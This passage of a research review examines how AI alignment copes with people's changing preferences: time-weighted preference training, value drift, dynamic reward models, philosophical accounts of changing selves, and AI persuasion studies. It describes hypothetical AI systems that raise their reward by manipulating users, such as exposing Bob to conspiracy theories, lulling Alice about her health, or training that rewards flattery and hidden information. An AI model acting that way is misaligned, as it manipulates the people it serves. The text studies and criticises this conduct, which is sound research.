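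A third experiment used real survey answers but simulated change over time by gradually moving the labels from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences with above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The researchers had kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 points between the two countries. Writing the time step into each prompt instead of changing the weights hardly helped.

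NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change, so the paper suggests that using it does no harm. That may be too optimistic for human data. A reward model always gives the same pair the same score, so discarding most of its labels does little harm. People often contradict themselves, so relying on fewer of their answers would do more.

NS-DPO also discounts older preferences at the same rate on every topic, though people's dislike of factual errors probably changes more slowly than their views on gender. *PEARL* (2026) develops a method of selective forgetting for cases where only some preferences have changed. In one of its tests, 75% of simulated users reversed their preferences over the first three of ten rounds and then kept the new ones. By the end, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than that of a simpler method that never explored. The researchers left out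 drift at a constant rate, which they consider unrealistic because people's preferences settle after a change. This is plausible for individuals, given how settled most adults were in the panel surveys, but cohort replacement can move a population's average for decades.

Other researchers change what the model learns from. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from a few fresh comparisons in its input, without retraining. It also uses people's response times, which indicate how strongly they preferred one option. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with raters who score answers one at a time and whose standards shift as they go. It converts their scores into comparisons, but only between items rated within the same short window, and it ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. This removes the effect of a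 rater becoming stricter, but it can't reconcile two windows in which the rater preferred opposite things.

A developer who keeps retraining a model has to avoid losing what it learned earlier. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes the goal as satisfying current preferences while staying close to earlier versions of the model. A number, λ, sets how much closeness matters. A high λ helps preserve a refusal to assist with poisoning someone, but it preserves outdated opinions equally well, so the developer still has to decide which old behaviour to keep.

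### When a model's expressed values are set

Reweighting comparisons can update a model's opinions only if comparisons shaped them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Value Drifts* by following four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through training. (The title refers to changes in a model's answers, not in people's values.) The models first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then trained on comparisons. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, adapted from the PRISM conversations, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

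The example answers had a large and rapid effect. Within the first 9% of training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral reply about immigration. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, became 15 points more likely to be supportive and hardly more neutral. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model that wrote its answers. A new model can therefore learn an old model's way of handling controversial subjects even if no rater asked for it.

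Training on two widely used sets of comparisons changed much less, according to the researchers. This fairly describes their results for DPO, which moved the probability of any type of reply by at most 13 points on the three topics they tabulate, but it understates the results for the other two methods. On climate change, the standard RLHF algorithm raised the share of supportive replies by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised it by 27.

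The researchers attribute the small shifts to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in style, such as length or tone, but took similar positions. To test this, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. Training on these with DPO strongly reinforced a position the model already leaned towards, but moved it only part of the way towards the opposite one. The standard RLHF algorithm still barely changed the model's replies on immigration, because it penalizes moving away from the starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

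A developer who collects new comparisons but keeps the old example answers may therefore update an assistant's style but leave most of its opinions unchanged. To change the opinions, the developer would have to replace the examples too, or ask people to compare answers that differ in values, as Zhang and colleagues did. Bhatia and colleagues used small models and didn't study pre-training, the earlier stage when a model learns from a huge body of text and may already pick up views.

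### Testing models against dated surveys

Two studies from 2026 suggest that asking a model how opinion has changed would be a poor substitute for running new surveys. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used 10,360 cases in which surveyors had asked people in the same country the same question in two different years. It gave six models the country and the year and asked them what percentage of people had chosen each answer.

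When opinion had shifted, the models mostly gave similar predictions for both years. In 80–87% of these cases, both predictions were closer to one year's survey than to the other's. Telling the models the year improved 20–44% of their predictions and made a similar share worse. The models correctly predicted the direction of large shifts in 82–94% of cases on family life, but only about half the time on democracy and inequality.

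Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They placed 40 countries on a map with two dimensions, traditional against secular-rational values and survival against self-expression, and compared how the countries had moved since about 1999 with what the models predicted. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical prediction covered between 45% and 68% of the real distance, depending on the model. Six countries had reversed direction at some point, and the models' predictions included the reversal in four of 24 cases (six countries for each of four models).

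Both studies also report that models lag behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Saha and colleagues left out the year, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46–48% of cases. Choosing among the available years at random would match the newest survey at most 50% of the time, and less often where there were more than two surveys. Daryani and colleagues estimate lags of 4.5 to 7 years, or 0.67 to 0.97 surveys. Since each country had three or four surveys, choosing one at random would give an average lag of at least one survey. Inaccuracy could therefore explain much of the apparent lag. On average, all four models were closest to the most recent survey, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also found the best match with recent opinion.

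These studies measure how well models predict people's opinions, which may differ from the opinions the models themselves express. A developer who used these predictions to update a target would probably underestimate most changes in opinion and miss most reversals.

### Following and predicting nine centuries of values

The methods above aim at present preferences. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that following people's current values tends to reinforce them, including any moral mistakes, and that developers should also try to anticipate moral progress. To test methods for this, they further trained Llama 3 models on texts, mostly English books and legal documents, from each century from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers summarised each model's values in 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions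 about moral choices and worldviews.

An AI system then moves through the nine centuries and learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in. In the third of its three tasks, the stand-in also trains on the AI system's outputs, so each influences the other. The table gives the scores for systems trained with DPO. Where the researchers report two variants, it gives the better score.

| Task | What earns a high score | Realign every century | Straight-line forecast | Curved forecast |
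|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Matching the current century's values | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict | Matching later centuries' values | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | Moving the stand-in towards later centuries' values | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

The first method repeats ordinary training on each century's preferences. The forecasting methods extend the trend in past preferences and train on the result. Forecasting did not help on the prediction task, which the researchers had designed it for. The curved forecast scored highest on the third task, but the first method did almost as well, scoring 38.6, when it used RLHF instead of DPO. With RLHF, both forecasting methods damaged the system so badly on that task that it could no longer follow instructions.

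Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and concede that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, which might explain why the scores are so close. If the 15th-century stand-in has nearly the same values as the 19th-century one, a system that hardly changes will do well at both following and predicting. Another limitation is that the scoring gives more credit for matching later centuries, so it counts any later change in values as progress.

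### Changes that people regret

NS-DPO weights a comparison by its date, regardless of why the person chose as they did. If people turn against a medicine, the method responds the same way whether they have read a new clinical trial or a false rumour.

Favouring recent data also makes manipulation easier. With γ at 0.95 and 100 equal time steps, the newest step has about 5% of the total weight, compared with 1% in ordinary DPO, so an organised group that submitted dishonest comparisons just before training would have about five times as much effect.

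People can also regret a preference that nobody manipulated. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that raters judge an answer when they receive it and may think differently after acting on it and seeing the outcome. Suppose a woman who is unhappy at work prefers cautious career advice in March. By July she prefers replies that encourage her to resign. She resigns in August and regrets it in September. A model trained in August gives her July comparisons more weight than her March ones, although she will soon agree with the March ones again. New comparisons in September would correct the model, but only after she has left her job.

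## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) to ask which request the assistant should follow. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would make her first instruction useless, since she gave it for exactly this situation. Methods that favour recent data would have the assistant help order the fast food simply because that request is more recent.

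The question gets harder when the assistant can affect what Alice wants. Suppose its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well. It reassures her, and she goes back to fast food, this time without guilt. She is truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified if someone had described this outcome at the start.

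### A model of people who change

The standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score:

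E[Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)], where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to H − 1

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and H is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for. The model has only one R, so it assumes the person's standards never change.

Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ to the model. θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition function gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ together. An action can therefore change both the world and the standards by which the person judges it.

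In this model, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities for how their cognitive state develops, compared with doing nothing, even if nobody intended it to. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. If one policy is, a developer can use it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which of those states to judge the policies by.

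Treating θ as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, does not avoid this decision, because the engineer still has to decide how the reward depends on θ. The obvious choice is to score each step by the person's θ at that step, but that is one of the contested answers. The difficulty lies in choosing an answer rather than in the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues also prove that a developer who has chosen one can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP, if necessary by recording the whole history in the state.

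What people ask for can change while their preferences stay the same. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because they're full still likes breakfast. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that any method of learning from human feedback can cleanly separate lasting preferences from hunger, mood and mistaken beliefs, so their θ includes all of them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

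In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions like this:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Expose him |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced, he wants the system always to show it to him. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

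Suppose the system maximises Bob's approval from moment to moment, scoring each step by the state he is in at the time. The totals depend on how far ahead it plans:

| Steps planned | Always do nothing | Always expose him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it scores higher by changing Bob's preferences. It loses 100 points only once, then earns 100 points each time it shows him the conspiracy theories he now likes. This can happen even if no developer wanted the system to spread them.

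A defender of moment-by-moment approval could object that if Bob minds so much about becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score should be low enough to outweigh all his later scores. Carroll and colleagues reply that if natural Bob may lower his score to −1,000 to prevent the change, influenced Bob may raise his to +1,000 to ensure it, and neither has a reason to stop at those numbers.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same in both states. Comparing ratings between people raises the same problem, though here both sets of ratings come from Bob. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and interference at 0 in their ordinary state, and at 25 and 20 in an altered state. In both states they prefer the system to do nothing, by the same 5 points. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points. Interfering at the first step moves the person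 into the altered state, so interfering for nine steps and stopping at the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system therefore interferes, even though the person prefers in both states that it do nothing.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could choose. They test each objective on Bob and on Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Derek isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. The table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system plans at least three steps ahead, unless the objective rules out planning that far.

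| Objective | What scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at that step | Exposes him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Their preferences at the end | Exposes him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | Their preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural-shift | The preferences they would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
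| Constrained | Real-time preferences, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Present preferences, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | All the preferences they could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

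Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective, since people click on what they like at that moment. The usual argument for the final objective is that people judge things better in hindsight, but it gives a system even more freedom to change people's preferences, because their earlier preferences don't count. A single step is enough to do this with Bob, who would score the exposure at +100 if exposed, but would score being left alone at only +10 if left alone.

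Carroll and colleagues say that RLHF for chatbots resembles the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Training can therefore reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. The resemblance is loose and depends on treating each piece of text as a step. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks myopic.

Serving a person's initial preferences seems safer, since the system gains nothing by changing them, but it can cause lock-in, where those preferences are kept in place. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. It will keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. According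 to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, personalised assistants make a similar assumption when they target the preferences they currently infer for a user.

The initial objective doesn't even reliably prevent influence. Derek's initial preferences favour a life of poetry, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he scores every step of that life at −10. The system changes his preferences as a side effect of satisfying his initial ones.

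The natural-shift objective fixes part of this. If Charlie would have come to question his thinking without the chatbot, his later doubts count in the scoring from the time he would have had them. But if he would never have questioned it by himself, the objective gives the chatbot no reason to help him question it. Since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, the system still makes him a poet.

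The constrained objective lets the system do anything that leaves the person's preferences developing exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the examples, only doing nothing qualifies, so a tutor or therapist built this way would be of little use. The developer also has to know what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a recommender because it has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as the default in one of their examples is somewhat arbitrary.

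A myopic system looks only one step ahead, so it won't accept a lower reward now to make the user easier to please later. It can still do harm when influencing the user raises its reward immediately, and it will miss useful plans that take several steps.

The privileged objective works well if the developer picks the right preferences, but the model gives no criterion for choosing them. They could be those of Bob in his natural state, or idealised preferences that nobody has, as in the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. Even a good choice may not last, because satisfying the chosen preferences can change the person's preferences, as it did with Derek.

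Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to allow influence only when it is clearly good. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better according to one state and at least as good according to all the rest. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

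Such agreement is rare. Bob's two states disagree about everything, so the system can only leave him alone. Even a version of Bob who may never exist can veto an action. Suppose a system could offer Bob a course on checking sources, which he would welcome. If he would hate it as a conspiracy theorist, the course fails the test, even if nobody ever turns him into one.

All eight objectives also fail to distinguish between cases that have the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same scores as Bob, so any objective that uses only these scores must either expose Bob and nudge Diana or leave both alone. Many people would want to protect Bob and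 nudge Diana, but a developer would need information that the scores don't contain to do that.

### Shorter plans and fresh data

Shortening the system's planning horizon is a partial remedy, and Bob is safe from a system that plans only one or two steps ahead. A shorter horizon prevents any influence that takes longer than the horizon, and it can make slower kinds not worthwhile for the system. A one-off penalty only lengthens the horizon at which influence becomes worthwhile. If Bob scored his first exposure at −10,000 instead of −100, changing him would still be worthwhile for a system that plans at least 113 steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with a long enough horizon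 will bring about the change.

Some influence, however, brings an immediate benefit and does its damage later. Clickbait earns a click now but erodes users' trust in the site, so a system with the shortest possible horizon will choose it and one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might also plan far enough ahead to find that addicted users watch more. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is worthwhile for a system that plans 6 to 15 steps ahead, but not for one that plans fewer or more. Adjusting the horizon to remove one kind of influence could therefore introduce another.

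It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, as Carroll and colleagues say YouTube's did in 2016. It looks myopic because it considers only its next choice. But its predictions are learned from sessions run by an earlier version, so they include the effects of whatever that version showed later. Each retrained version improves on the last one's choices, and if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining converges on the choices a far-sighted planner would have made.

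Retraining doesn't reliably undo lock-in either. If a developer collects new preferences from Bob after the system has converted him, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new data will support the old policy. Fresh data can correct a system that has fallen behind people's preferences, but developers can't tell from that data alone that the system produced those preferences.

### What philosophers say about earlier and later selves

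Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks whether someone who once wanted above all to be a poet, but no longer does, has any reason to write poems now. Most of us would say he has little or none, yet we also think it foolish to ignore what we will want in future. If preferences matter equally whenever we hold them, past ones should count too. Otherwise, we need a reason to treat past and future preferences differently.

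This gives some reason to discount Alice's first request, which is also in the past. But her case may differ from the poet's, because she foresaw that she would ask for fast food and gave instructions for it. Much then depends on why she is asking. If she has reconsidered and decided that her health matters less than she used to believe, her first request has lost its basis, as the poet's ambition had. If she is just hungry, she may still hold the view that led to her first request.

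Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person making a decision should use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves:

V(plan) = Σ w_i × u_i(plan), with weights w_i that add up to 1

Here u_i is self i's score for the plan. The formula resembles the weighted average over different people, and it is attractive for similar reasons, since no single self dictates the result.

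We can test it on Bob. Let w be the fraction of the total weight given to his future selves. If the system always leaves him alone, all his selves are in the natural state and score each step at 10. If it always exposes him, his past and present selves score each step at −100 and his future selves score it at +100, so the average is −100(1 − w) + 100w = 200w − 100. That is more than 10 whenever w is above 55%. Suppose every year of Bob's life gets equal weight, and he is 30 and will live to 80. His future selves then have 50/80 of the weight, or 62.5%, and the average is 25, so the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If he were 40, the average would be 0 and the system should leave him alone.

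Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, so he could avoid this result. But the test shows that when an AI system helps determine which future self exists, it can choose the plan that creates the most enthusiastic supporters of that plan. To prevent this, we could give little weight to selves that the system created through manipulation, but we would first need to know which influence counts as manipulation. The result also depends on whether we count selves that never come to exist. Suppose we count the conspiracy theorist that Bob might have become, even when the system leaves Bob alone. That self scores leaving Bob alone at −100 per step, and the weight at which exposure wins falls from 55% to about 35%.

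Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward but raise two objections. The first is that a person's present values may already include how much they care about their future selves. Natural Bob's −100 could already take into account that he would be a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case the average counts the future Bob twice.

Their other objection is that reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if the person reassesses them at every decision. Suppose the present self always gets half the weight, while past and future selves get a quarter each. Natural Bob considers what the system should do if he comes across conspiracy theories by accident. By his weights, returning him to his natural state scores 10 per step and further exposure scores −50, so he tells the system to bring him back. After the accident, his present self is a conspiracy theorist.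 By the new weights, further exposure scores 50 and bringing him back scores −45, so the system would abandon the plan in the situation he made it for.

L. A. Paul doubts that weighing selves can work for some decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that an experience such as having a child can teach people something they couldn't have imagined and also change what they care about. Someone without children therefore can't work out how good parenthood would be for them and compare it with staying childless. An AI system couldn't solve this by learning from the reports of thousands of parents, because parenthood has already changed those people. Using their reports to decide for someone who isn't a parent yet would be the final objective again, and natural Bob could object that conspiracy theorists are also glad they found what they believe is the truth. Paul suggests that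 people can instead choose whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant could give them information for that choice, but it couldn't make the choice by adding up scores.

### Learning to want less

Some changes in preference look suspect because of how they came about. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unintentionally come to want only what they can get. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes poor women in India who had accepted unequal pay or a husband's violence as part of a woman's life. Nussbaum concludes that satisfied preferences are a poor measure of how well people are doing, and argues that everyone should have certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and safe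 from violence.

An AI system trained to increase people's satisfaction can succeed by lowering their expectations, as Alice's assistant did when it soothed her worries. Suppose a lonely man asks an assistant to help him make friends. Making friends is slow and often disappointing, so the assistant may get better ratings by making him content to spend his evenings chatting with it. He would then rate those evenings highly, and every objective based on his later preferences would count them as a success.

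But an AI shouldn't dismiss all adaptive preferences. A runner who loses the use of her legs may come to love chess, and it would be cruel for an assistant to keep reminding her of her old ambition. Elster distinguishes the fox's unconscious change from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. A developer could check whether a preference survives when the lost option becomes available again, such as by asking the lonely man what he prefers after he has spent some evenings with other people. Bob's scores, however, don't record how his preferences came about.

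### Governing how preferences form

If the history of a preference matters, a developer could aim for a good process of change instead of choosing between the preferences that result. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes this, starting from three claims that it supports with research from psychology and economics. First, preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. Second, they change over time. Third, people partly construct them through interaction, including with AI systems, so no system can avoid influencing them to some extent.

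They would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's layers of preference don't conflict too much |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person doesn't much regret what happened |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy |
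| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Epistemic integrity depends on whether a person's preferences rest on false beliefs, which the scores in the Bob example don't measure. Bob's conversion depends on false beliefs, whereas Diana doesn't have to believe anything false to feel better after a workout. The system could therefore protect Bob and still nudge Diana. Kanwal and Tran also report that some students in their earlier research based their educational preferences on mistaken folk theories, and that these preferences changed when the students learned the facts. However, the constraint covers only factual errors, and somebody has to decide what counts as one.

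The other constraints rule out less than they appear to. Alice's craving for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health. The assistant can remove the conflict by getting her to stop caring about her health, and the formula for inner coherence would count this as an improvement because it measures only how much the layers conflict. Kanwal and Tran intend a better resolution, as in their example of someone who works to support their family, finds that the work has started to harm family life, and adjusts the work to restore coherence. To get this result, the formula would have to specify which layer should change.

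Reflective endorsement doesn't help Alice either, because the Alice who looks back is the final Alice, and she approves. The final objective has the same weakness, though reflective endorsement only limits what the system may do and isn't its goal. Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from telling Alice that fast food is healthy, but the assistant could still distract her or encourage her to live for the moment.

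That leaves bounded influence, which limits both the total shift and the shift at each step:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

Δ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences at step t under the system and under the baseline. Whether this protects Alice depends on B and δ, for which Kanwal and Tran give no values. The measure can also miss influence because it compares averages. If a system had an even chance of pushing someone to one political extreme or the other, their expected position would stay in the middle and the formula would show no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

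The baseline matters as much as the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in educational ones. With a tutor as the baseline, a teaching system could change students a great deal and stay within its limits, which avoids the paralysis of the constrained objective. But a developer could justify almost any amount of influence by choosing a baseline that is influential enough.

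*Constructive Alignment* is a workshop paper without experiments, and Kanwal and Tran leave the layers, the distance measures, the limits and the baseline for others to specify. They criticize unambiguous desirability as so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. This criticism is fair, but their own framework prevents that result only if somebody makes the value judgments that Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid. The framework does require developers to write those judgments down as separate limits, so other people can object to them.

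### The charge of paternalism

A system that decides which of someone's preferences to trust may treat them like a child. This objection could be made to Kanwal and Tran, who think that shaping preferences is sometimes a duty, as in moral education and the treatment of addiction. They add that when a person's preferences are already developing towards addiction or violence, not intervening may fail to protect that person's agency.

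This is plausible in clear cases, but schools and doctors usually work under laws, professional rules and scrutiny from parents or patients, and their methods are fairly visible. An assistant can change what someone wants through thousands of small choices about what to mention, and the person may never notice. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a long-term companion would need stronger guarantees than a tool people use once.

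Leaving people's preferences alone can be disrespectful too. Once energised, Diana wants the trainer to ignore her wishes when she is tired, so a trainer that respects those wishes overrules her energised preference. Carroll and colleagues discuss two tests from the literature on nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they judge it afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew responded in 2022 with a stricter test, which requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. That protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana while she is tired. Unambiguous desirability is similarly strict because it extends Pettigrew's test to longer sequences of actions.

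Developers could make more progress by asking people directly how they want a system to influence them. Diana could ask for nudges on evenings when she is tired, and Bob could ask never to see conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, through the scores, and suggest extending it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people bind themselves in this way, often by asking someone else to enforce a rule. An AI system might enforce such a rule more dependably than a friend, although the user could still switch it off.

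Alice did give such an instruction, but the assistant still has to decide when she may withdraw it. A permanent instruction would let her earlier self control her for good, but one she could withdraw at any moment would have no effect. One compromise would be a waiting period that she agrees to at the start. If she asks for fast food at nine in the evening, the assistant refuses but offers to drop the rule in two days if she still wants that. A craving would probably pass by then, while a real change of mind would last and be delayed only briefly. The waiting period would also need some limit on influence, so that the assistant does not try to sway her in the meantime.

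Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that arrangements like this can be acceptable even if none is provably best, because people manage without a theory when they help friends whose wishes change. But a developer who sets the wrong waiting period or limit on influence affects every user of the assistant, far more people than a friend who misjudges Alice does.

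## How AI use feeds back into the values of a whole population

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. If those conversations change what people think, even slightly, they could change the aggregate views that developers later measure and use as a target. Whether they do depends on how much AI systems can change people's views, how long the changes last and whether they tend in the same direction.

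### How far one conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The table shows each kind of persuader's effect compared with that group.

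| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

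The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

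Tomašev and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar findings. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, when it knew basic facts about its human opponent, was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that were not tied. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

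### Changed opinions and changed values

All these experiments measured opinions about particular policies or facts, or a single act of giving. Someone who cares about children's health might oppose a tax on sugar, read 37 claims about how well such taxes work, and end up supporting one while still judging it by the same standard. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade by providing information, which makes this kind of change especially likely. To show that a conversation changed someone's values, researchers would have to find the person applying a new standard to questions the conversation didn't cover, and still applying it months later.

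The fading also fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults mostly return to settled views. But the remaining 1.9 points came from a single 15-minute encounter with a stranger. Daily use of an assistant might renew the effect before it fades, and we can't tell from the experiments whether repeated effects add up.

The average moves only if the shifts also have a common direction. If campaigns on both sides of an issue use equally persuasive AI, many people may change their minds while overall support stays the same. Everyday assistants aren't usually meant to persuade anyone, but they could still push people in the same direction, because Zhang and colleagues found that their answers vary far less than people's do.

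Evidence that AI use affects a whole population is stronger for writing than for values. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites studies in which AI-generated text was less varied in style and vocabulary, and people who used AI produced more ideas, but the ideas were more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how sharing an assistant could make each writer easier to understand while making the population's language less diverse. Neither paper establishes that values are converging, because people can write alike and still value different things.

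### A model of people and assistants that learn from each other

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The model uses three lists of numbers. V represents a person's values, M is the assistant's record of those values, and E represents the values that would serve the person best in present conditions, which the researchers call the environment. An ageing population or a new technology can change E.

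At each step, the person and the assistant change as follows:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The person's values move a fraction w of the way towards the environment, because living by outdated values has disadvantages. They also move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's record of them. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on the person. The assistant moves its record a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. Since λ is less than 1, the record is an average of the person's past values, weighted towards recent ones.

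The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards friends' values. The researchers prove that this pull does not change the population's average when everyone faces the same environment, so we can leave it out here.

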